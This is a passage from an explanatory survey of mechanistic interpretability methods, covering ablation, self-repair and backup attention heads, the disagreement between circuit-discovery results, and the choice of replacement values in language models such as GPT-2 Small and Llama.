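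A successful swap shows that later layers respond to a change along a direction as the algorithm predicts. To conclude that the network ordinarily uses that direction, we also need to know that the value along it varies between ordinary runs and that this variation affects the output without relying on a state that only the swap creates. Swapping the whole component, as in the ticket example, is a quick first check, though it can fail for other reasons if the component also carries other information. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything passed forward at a given word position goes through it and no direct route can bypass the swap. They also checked which attention heads write to their own residual-stream direction and whether the later heads respond to it.

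By these standards, the evidence that Llama adds months as numbers is stronger than swaps alone could provide. Feucht and colleagues searched the residual stream, identified neurons that write to the directions they found, and showed that the model's ordinary answers get much worse when they set those neurons to zero. However, setting neurons to zero can also put a network in an unusual state.

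## Ablation experiments: redundancy and self-repair

Feucht and colleagues inferred that Llama relies on 28 neurons for addition because setting them to zero made its answers much worse. If removing a part leaves the output unchanged, however, the model may still normally use that part, because another part may be able to do the same job.

### Redundant and cancelling parts

Suppose one network computes y = max(a, b) and another computes y = a − b, and that a and b are both 1 on some input. Here, ablating a part means setting it to zero.

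| Ablated | Output of max(a, b) | Output of a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | −1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, ablating either part alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the output by 1. The duplicate ticket count h3 behaved this way. In the second network, ablating one part raises the output by 1 and ablating the other lowers it by 1, but ablating both changes nothing. An experimenter therefore has to ablate parts both singly and together to detect both pairs. Nobody can test every combination in a real model, since even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small have more than 10^43 combinations.

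Single ablations can also miss cancellation if b is a copy of a, because both then change together, like the two readings of the day that cancelled in the ticket network.

Philosophers use similar cases to argue against defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. If two stones hit a window together, each hard enough to break it, they overdetermine the break, and neither was necessary. In preemption, one stone breaks the window just before a second would have, so the first caused the break even though the window would have broken without it. The max network is a case of overdetermination, and a network with a backup part that stays inactive until another part fails is a case of preemption.

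*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) asks whether the part of a network responsible for an output in such cases is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that would compensate for its loss. The paper suggests looking for an answer in Joseph Halpern's *Actual Causality* (2016). Halpern's account lets us hold other facts as they actually were while we remove the candidate cause. If we take away the first stone but hold fixed the fact that the second never touched the glass, the window survives, so the first stone counts as the cause. To apply the same test to a network, we ablate one part while freezing another at the output it had in the intact run. Freezing doesn't separate the two parts of the max network, because the output still doesn't depend on a when b is held at 1. Halpern's account treats a and b together as the cause in that case.

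### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers came across preemption early in the study of language models. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification, a task that requires choosing the right one of two names. They found three attention heads, the name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had contributed little, which they called backup name movers, copied the name instead. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

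McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They used prompts to be completed with a fact, such as which sport a person plays. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so one can calculate how much it adds directly to a word's logit, which is called its direct effect. Ablating a layer should lower the logit of the model's highest-scoring word by at least the layer's direct effect, and by more if later layers also depend on that layer. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the direct effect.

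*The Hydra Effect* reports that when an attention layer is ablated, later layers compensate in two ways. Another attention layer increases its contribution, which the paper calls the Hydra effect after the monster that regrows its heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lower it less. These changes were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the word's score.

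A toy model shows why erasure and self-repair are easy to confuse. An early part contributes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later part adds f, so the output is x + f. Under erasure, f is always −x. Under self-repair, f is 0 if x equals u; otherwise, f is u. Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both cases, at 0 under erasure and at u under self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from one type of prompt to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the difference of 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was imperfect, since ablation usually still lowered the logit slightly. It was also noisy, varying widely from word to word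 for a single head and sometimes exceeding the head's direct contribution, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that one mechanism could explain all this.

Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. A helpful head's output usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so ablating the head shrinks the stream. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains, without any other component taking over the head's work. Suppose the right word's logit is 10 and the head supplies 0.5 of it. If the ablation shrinks the stream by 2 per cent, the new logit is 9.5 / 0.98 = 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct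 effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

Other repair comes from neurons that cancel part of the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair in an MLP block, but the neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

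### Ablating each head twice

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name movers in GPT-2 Small and measured the margin, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. Ablating the three name movers lowered the margin by 0.28 from 2.57, which reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 13 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Ablating the eight known backups lowered it by 0.30, so by this test neither group matters much. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone (0.67).

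To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact network and once after ablating a chosen primary set, here the three name movers. The score of a candidate u is

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u without the primary set) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact network).

E measures the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes, with each word weighted by its normal probability, averaged over prompts. Raising all logits by the same amount has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that matters equally with and without the name movers also scores zero, however important it is.

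They prove that some common scores, calculated from the intact network alone, can't do this job. Their example has a backup b and an irrelevant part n, both normally 1, and a logit

z = q + (1 − q)·b,

where q is 1 while the primary part works and 0 after its ablation. For values of 0 and 1, this is the same as max(q, b).

| Ablated | Logit with the primary part | Logit without the primary part |
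|---|---|---|
| Neither b nor n | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| n | 1 | 1 |

In the intact network, b and n have the same activation, and ablating or slightly changing either one has no effect, because the formula multiplies b by 1 − q = 0 and leaves out n. Any score based only on these facts must rate b and n equally. Without the primary part, ablating b lowers the logit by 1 and ablating n still has no effect.

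The proof concerns facts about one part at a time. We can detect the backup, b, without completely removing the primary part. If we weaken the primary part slightly, to q = 0.9, ablating b lowers the logit by 0.1.

The interaction between two parts is their joint effect minus their separate effects, which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the max network. A candidate can interact with each of the three name movers, with each pair of them and with all three. A second proof shows that the change in the candidate's effect equals the sum of all these interactions, so the researchers can find the sum without measuring every combination. But interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

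Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 other heads in GPT-2 Small. The figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not on the list of backups, which would be 0.5 if the ranking were random.

| Basis of the ranking | Chance of ranking the backup higher |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best standard attribution score from the intact network | 0.665 |
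| Effect of ablating the head without the name movers | 0.758 |
| Difference between the two ablation effects | 0.941 |

The ranking is good but not exact, since its top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups. It depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen to disturb the output about as much, the average was 0.40. LayerNorm doesn't explain the result, because when the researchers held normalisation fixed, the figure rose to 0.983 and the backups kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effects.

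Two other measurements on the intact network also identified the backups. Ranking heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to the right name gave 0.96, though this uses prior knowledge of what name movers do. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers only a part's activation, its local sensitivity and its own ablation effect, but both show that real backups can be detectable in the intact network.

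Gong and colleagues tested whether the backups carry out the repair by ablating the name movers and freezing the eight known backups at their intact outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90, while freezing a random eight lowered it by 0.27, though the figure for random heads varied a lot between samples.

The evidence from other circuits is more limited, because only this one has a documented list of backups. In twelve tests with different prompts and primary sets, the score correlated only weakly with how much repair each head carried out (0.12 on average). In eight other language models, the researchers ablated the main heads for continuing repeated sequences. In every model, also ablating the highest-scoring heads did more damage than also ablating random heads.

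The changes inside GPT-2 Small are much larger than the change in its margin:

| Heads | Direct contribution to the margin, intact | After ablating the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight known backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by about 1.1, but the other heads' rose by about 1.2. In the intact network, these other heads had, on balance, reduced the model's preference for the right name. Much of the compensation therefore came from the loss of this opposing effect rather than from the known backups.

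### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute self-repair in general to such opposition. They argue that the parts that seem to compensate after an ablation were already responding to the ablated part, and that the ablation only changes how much signal they receive.

The researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly over half of the verdict. They then set the core to a series of values, each specified by a dose λ. At λ = 1, the core has its normal value for the statement. At λ = −1, it has its value for the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two.

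Suppose a core neuron is at 6 on a true statement and at 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, a dose of λ sets it to 4 + 2λ. Replacing its value with the average of the two is a dose of 0, and replacing it with zero is a dose of −2, well past the dose of −1 that would match the partner. In an ordinary ablation, then, the neuron's usual values determine the dose, not the experimenter. This may help explain why zero and resample ablation disagreed completely about the same neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026).

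At each dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of a later part of the model to the right verdict. They replaced the part's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here, own is the part's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is the slope. A part with a positive slope passes on the core's signal, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a relay. A part with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight.

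One neuron in Llama has own = −0.011 and γ = −0.032 on true statements. Its contribution is −0.043 in the intact model, −0.011 with a neutral core and +0.021 with a reversed one, so it goes from slightly opposing the right verdict to slightly supporting it. All three values lie on the same line, but a researcher who compared only the intact and reversed cases might think the neuron had been recruited as a replacement.

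The researchers tested 81 later neurons and other directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. Curves predicted these results even better, so the evidence supports a smooth response more than an exactly straight one. The response levels off beyond λ = −1.

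LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the cases checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's larger estimate, because deletion shrinks the residual stream and replacing one ordinary value with another doesn't necessarily do so.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small, varying two of its three name movers and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. The steepest slope was −0.89, for a head that earlier work had linked to copy suppression, which means lowering the logit of whatever word the model is about to predict. The next steepest was −0.13. Of the eight backups on Gong and colleagues' list, four followed the law and two had no reliable slope. The other two can't respond to the varied name movers because they are in the same layer.

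### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe parts that become active when others fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe parts that were already active. To compare these accounts, suppose a primary part adds p to the output, where p is normally 1, and a later part compensates for its loss in one of three ways.

| Later part | Its contribution at p = 1 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0 |
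|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight: −0.7p | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| Gradual backup: 0.7(1 − p) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Switch: 0.7 if p = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

Completely ablating the primary part lowers the output by 0.3 instead of 1 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. Halving p distinguishes the switch from the other two. The counterweight differs from both backups in the intact network, where only the counterweight contributes anything.

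The gradual backup is dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense and also follows a straight line with a negative slope. The backup in their proof follows such a line too, because the effect of ablating b is 1 − q. A part can therefore fit both accounts, which conflict only over switches.

Neither paper has clear evidence of a switch. Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps and measured how much ablating a known backup then lowered the margin. On average, the effect rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise is almost linear and doesn't start at zero, so on average these backups are neither switches nor completely dormant. However, the average would also rise smoothly if heads switched on at different points on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a part with no response until the ablation would be an exception to their account, and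 that they haven't ruled such parts out.

Their description of compensation as standing opposition doesn't fit every counterweight. The slope measures how a contribution changes, not whether it is negative. A head that contributes 0.1 in the intact network and 0.2 with a neutral core has a slope of −0.1, although it supports the right answer in both cases. The known backups in GPT-2 Small support the right name on balance in the intact network, by 0.57. A more accurate description is that the name movers' signal limits the backups' support.

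The results for head 10.6 (head 6 in layer 10) are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 after they ablate the name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. Ahmad and colleagues varied only two of the three name movers and measured a different kind of effect, which may be enough to explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the head responds to whether any name has been copied, regardless of which one. Such a head would respond to deletion but not to a dose, because a dose replaces one name's signal with another's and preserves whatever the two have in common.

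Both kinds of compensation can occur in one network. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result exactly into

loss in margin = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − effect of normalisation.

When ten heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the network made up for 97% of their contribution. Copy-suppression heads made up for 32% by suppressing the correct name less, the backup response for 51%, and normalisation for 14%. The backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, so it may include other components that also suppress the correct name less. It doesn't show that any of these components had been inactive before the ablation.

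The amount of repair also depended on model size. In Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues compared ablations that each removed a contribution of 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model fully compensated, but the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38. On this task, an ablation would therefore badly underestimate the heads' contribution in the small model but be much more accurate in the large one.

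### Whether a backup is a feature

Even if a feature must be something the network uses, a counterweight can qualify, because it affects the intact network's output on ordinary inputs. However, an ablation may suggest the wrong role for it. Someone who discovered the Llama neuron by reversing the core might call it a spare truth detector, but in ordinary runs it slightly pushes the output away from the correct verdict.

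A perfectly dormant backup does not count as a feature while the primary part works. A probe might recover a name from it, but changing that name would have no effect, like changing the day in the ticket network. The backup would be a feature only of the network with the primary part removed.

This conclusion may depend on the choice of inputs. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small also copy names in some ordinary text, even when nothing is ablated. So these heads do use names, and "backup" describes their role in one type of sentence.

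Another option is to group all the parts that carry the same information into one feature, as causal abstraction can do with the duplicate ticket counts. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words, but whose ablation barely changed the language model's predictions. The paper interprets this as redundancy rather than irrelevance and recommends ablating the direction that such units share, which removes the information from all of them at once. This approach doesn't help with cancelling parts, because ablating them together has no effect. Methods that score pieces of a network's weights by how far each must stay intact must also handle duplicates.

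Whether an explanation should include a dormant head also depends on what the explanation is for. An account of how a model completes ordinary sentences can leave out a head that is dormant on all of them. But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the heads behind it can't ignore that head, because deleting the others may activate it.

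## Repeated analyses: dependence on hypothesis, task and type of intervention

Anyone who runs an ablation or a swap has to choose a hypothesis, a set of inputs and a replacement value. If a feature is a property of the network, researchers who make different reasonable choices should still find the same feature. Several studies have repeated an analysis under different choices to test this.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

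In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which of these the network uses, and where.

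In a circuit search, they tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate that each neuron in these circuits could represent. In an algorithm search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention.

The circuit search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. The algorithm search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

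One circuit can have two interpretations. For example, suppose h1 = A − B and h2 = B − A, and the network outputs "true" if either neuron exceeds 0.5.

| A, B | h1, h2 | Gates if "true" means above 0.5 | Gates if "true" means above −0.5 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | false, false | true, true | false |
| 0, 1 | −1, 1 | false, true | false, true | true |
| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | true, false | true, false | true |
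| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | false, false | true, true | false |

With a cut-off of 0.5, h1 represents "A without B", and the answer is true if either gate is true. With a cut-off of −0.5, h1 represents "A, or not B", and the answer is true if either gate is false. Both interpretations fit all four inputs, but a swap distinguishes them. If we copy h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0), the network outputs "true". The 0.5 cut-off predicts this because h1 changes from false to true, whereas the −0.5 cut-off predicts no change because h1 was already true.

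Méloux and colleagues did not use swaps to check the interpretations in their circuit search, which may partly explain why the search found so many more. They also didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a perfect circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as another perfect circuit. But all 159 matches passed the swap test. The theorem that any network can match any algorithm relies on very elaborate maps, whereas these matches only assign ranges of activations to "true" and "false".

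When the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match with an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates did not reduce it further.

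### Different circuits in the same language model

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers repeat the search and compare the results. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could identify the indirect object with all connections outside the circuit set to zero. After finding one, they penalised the next search for reusing its connections. This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of all the connections in either circuit. Two random circuits of these sizes would overlap by about 2 per cent.

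Even without the penalty, the searches found different circuits. Twenty searches from different random starts produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.95 per cent. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model's normal operation. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that each circuit can do the task on its own. Setting about 96 per cent of the connections to zero produces a very unusual network, and a search may find a way for that network to do the task that the intact model doesn't use. The overlap between circuits also depends on the target of the search. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent when the target was the right name, but by 34 per cent when it was the model's full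 set of word probabilities.

Circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should predict D. The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the words were. In the largest model, even two circuits for equally common words overlapped by only 38.5 per cent on average. Yet connections found only with one group of words, such as rare words, also improved accuracy on other groups. Across the five models, this benefit was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the benefit to the original group.

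To check that this test could detect separate mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers that either copied a word from the prompt or recalled one from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in six of these models. In those six, connections specific to copying gave no benefit on recall, and vice versa.

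Their swaps of internal states between rare and common words are weaker evidence. The swaps succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time in all but the smallest model, but they replaced the entire state at the last word, mostly in one of the final few layers. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so a swap could succeed whatever mechanism had produced that answer.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) argues that differences between circuits can't always be explained as different descriptions of one mechanism. Using published software, Mahale varied seven choices in an analysis of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, including the search method, the replacement value and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay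 mainly in early, middle or late layers. The claims differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs. When Mahale left size out of the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the claims still differed in 27.1 per cent of pairs.

Any two of Mahale's circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60 per cent of examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracy. But many of these circuits barely perform the task, so they can't all be versions of one successful mechanism. A third have only ten connections, and the smallest are right about 51 per cent of the time. Agreement was still close to chance among the largest circuits, which are about 95 per cent accurate.

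Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78 to 93 per cent between circuits in the four larger models, but they don't correct for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would agree 82 per cent of the time. The benefit of connections across word groups is therefore better evidence for a shared mechanism than the agreement figures.

Some of the variation comes from the search itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the overlap between circuits averaged 56 per cent when the researchers drew new samples from the same data, and circuits were less stable in larger models. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a search method that gives more stable circuits without making them less faithful to the model.

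### Choosing the replacement value

Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, or how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate everything else. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification preserved 87 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components, and fell when they ablated at every word position or used values from another prompt instead of averages for the ablation. In one version, the median score was well over 100 per cent.

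A circuit's score also depends on whether its preference is divided by the model's before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 2 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 70 per cent, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 50 and 150, gives 100 per cent. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method.

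*Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes a way to choose the replacement value. The paper uses the term spoofing for damage that comes from the replacement value rather than from the lost information. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(output with the component set to a, normal output)].

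E is the average over the chosen inputs. In the ticket network, h1 is 2 for order A and 4 for order B, and the prices are 6 and 12. The mean squared error in the price is 90 if we set h1 to zero, 18 if we draw its value at random from the two orders, and 9 if we set it to its mean of 3. The mean is also the optimal constant here, though it isn't always. All three methods remove all the information h1 contained about the current order, so the additional error from using zero comes from the choice of replacement value.

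Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage done by the usual methods was spoofing. However, if a component has the same value on every chosen input, that value is the optimal constant, so optimal ablation shows no effect even if the network couldn't work without the component.

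*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* gives an example of such a component in a trained model. The researcher asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 neurons that mattered when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions, so they seemed to be a general mechanism for choosing capitals.

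But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, even when the right answer had a different letter. The neurons' activations hardly varied, typically differing from their averages by only 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The two ablations therefore support different conclusions. The model's answer depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there is no sign that they help it distinguish Paris from Stockholm.

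### Variables that stay constant

Swapping a variable's value between two runs has no effect if the value is the same in both, so which variables count as features can depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose a new ticket network stores the number of tickets as h1 and the price per ticket as r, and computes the total as h1·r. Order A is for two adult tickets at 3 euros each, order B is for four adult tickets at the same price, and order C is for four child tickets at 2 euros each.

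| Swap | Total before the swap | After swapping h1 | After swapping r |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B into A | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| From C into B | 12 | 12 | 8 |

A researcher who tests only adult orders will conclude that h1 is a feature and r isn't, while one who compares only B with C will conclude the opposite. Mean and optimal ablation on adult orders leave r at 3, so they also fail to detect it. Zero ablation detects r, because the total falls to 0, but it doesn't show what r represents.

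Miller and colleagues found the same problem in X-Proportion, a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position, which doesn't depend on the text. Swapping in a value from another text therefore leaves the position intact, but zero ablation destroys it. Three automatic search methods had appeared to make mistakes because they used or approximated swaps, but their results were compared with a supposedly correct circuit that included every connection needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the connections needed under swaps, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

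Pooling inputs can also make a part look more important than it is. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit of only three connections in GPT-2 was enough to produce the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. Removing these connections from larger circuits cut accuracy to about chance, and when they were excluded from the search, the researchers found no good circuit for the whole task. But when the researchers separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order without these connections.

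### Transfer between tasks

A dataset may also mix examples that the model handles differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B for addition and another for remembering which object is in which box. On their faithfulness scale, 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit ablated.

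| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each specialised circuit works only on its own task, but the circuit from the mixed dataset works on both. All but 2 per cent of its connections appear in at least one of the specialised circuits. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit contains a single mechanism.

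Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task, such as prompts that name two people and prompts that name three. Of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The 7 pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence for distinct mechanisms than the 86, because one-way transfer could mean that one variant requires everything the other does and more.

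Other results show more reuse. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which circuits for indirect object identification and for a task about coloured objects shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads. This overlap does not show that the heads do the same thing in both tasks. Swaps provide more direct evidence of reuse. For example, Feucht and colleagues moved a sum from an addition problem into a question about months. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports that a set of directions found with distributed alignment search transferred across types of discourse context, and compares the effect of these directions with that of random ones.

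But successful transfer doesn't establish what a component represents. The 12 neurons for capital questions transferred to new questions because they did much the same thing on all of them. The same study found a different pattern with questions that require two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer Scar, the model first has to work out that the main character is Simba. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had shown that removing 18 neurons from a larger model changed its answer from Scar to Simba.

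The researcher tested such questions on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, the researcher replaced the values of 12 selected neurons with those from the simpler question about the main character. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing random neurons never did.

A group of 12 neurons has 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the preference, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it. Such subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The researcher chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the link with the margin is tentative.

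The groups had similar effects on reworded versions of the same question, but much weaker effects on other questions. A group typically reduced the margin by 152 to 189 per cent on its own question, depending on the model, and by 9 to 18 per cent on other questions. A reduction of more than 100 per cent reverses the preference. These neurons are therefore more specific than the capital group, but they don't clearly represent the intermediate answer. Inserting values from an unrelated two-fact question still reduced the margin by 85 to 92 per cent, so a large part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer.

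### Relative features or incomplete criteria

These disagreements may arise because features are relative to a question, as causes are on some philosophical accounts. If someone asks why a house burned down on Tuesday and not on Monday, the answer may be a faulty wire. If they ask why it burned when a house in an airless chamber wouldn't have, the answer is oxygen. The answers don't conflict, because each question involves a different comparison. Alternatively, the tests may be incomplete and accept explanations that a better definition would reject.

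We can compare these readings by checking whether the disagreement disappears once we specify the question fully. The disagreements about X-Proportion and the capital neurons do disappear. Zero ablation tests whether the network needs a component to have roughly its usual value, while a swap tests whether the network needs that value to vary with the input. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation for finding what makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation for finding how it chooses between two names. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that an interpretation, as a hypothesis about a circuit, depends on the chosen level of detail, so one circuit can have several interpretations.

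Three studies favour the view that the criteria are incomplete. Méloux and colleagues fixed the network, the behaviour and the test for XOR, and still found explanations that placed different algorithms in the same network. Chen and colleagues found different circuits when they changed only the random start. Relativity doesn't explain either result. In Mahale's study, fixing the measure of success reduced disagreement from 73 to 59 per cent, and fixing any other single choice left it at 70 per cent or more.

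Stricter criteria can rule out some of the alternative explanations. Circuits were more alike when they had to match all of the model's word probabilities. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also allow that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network.

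But redundancy and self-repair make it possible for a network to use several routes, and a criterion that always selected one circuit would then wrongly treat one route as the only mechanism. The copying experiments suggest describing the computation in less detail. Makou and colleagues found that, in the four larger models, the connections shared by circuits for at least three of the five sets of words recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Those shared connections include many of the heads that match repeated sequences and copy the next word. The evidence that the models copy in this way is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of connections.

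## Constructed counterexamples and measured sensitivity: directions that later layers respond to

A circuit search begins with a task, and researchers who don't want to choose one often train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and treat the directions it learns as features. In 2025, two interpretability researchers argued that this finds features of the activations, the units that describe the activations most briefly, rather than features of the model, the units the model's own computations work with. To find the model's features, they suggest looking for the set of units that makes the causal graph of the whole model as simple as possible. They illustrated the difference between the two kinds of features with four constructed cases.

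### Four constructed cases

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and adds them. In its data, y always equals x², so the activations lie on a curve through (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The network doesn't use this relationship and would add 1 and 9 the same way it adds 3 and 9. An autoencoder may still learn a feature for each segment of the curve, because the curve is a real pattern in the data. Any large dataset contains more such patterns than a network of limited size can use.

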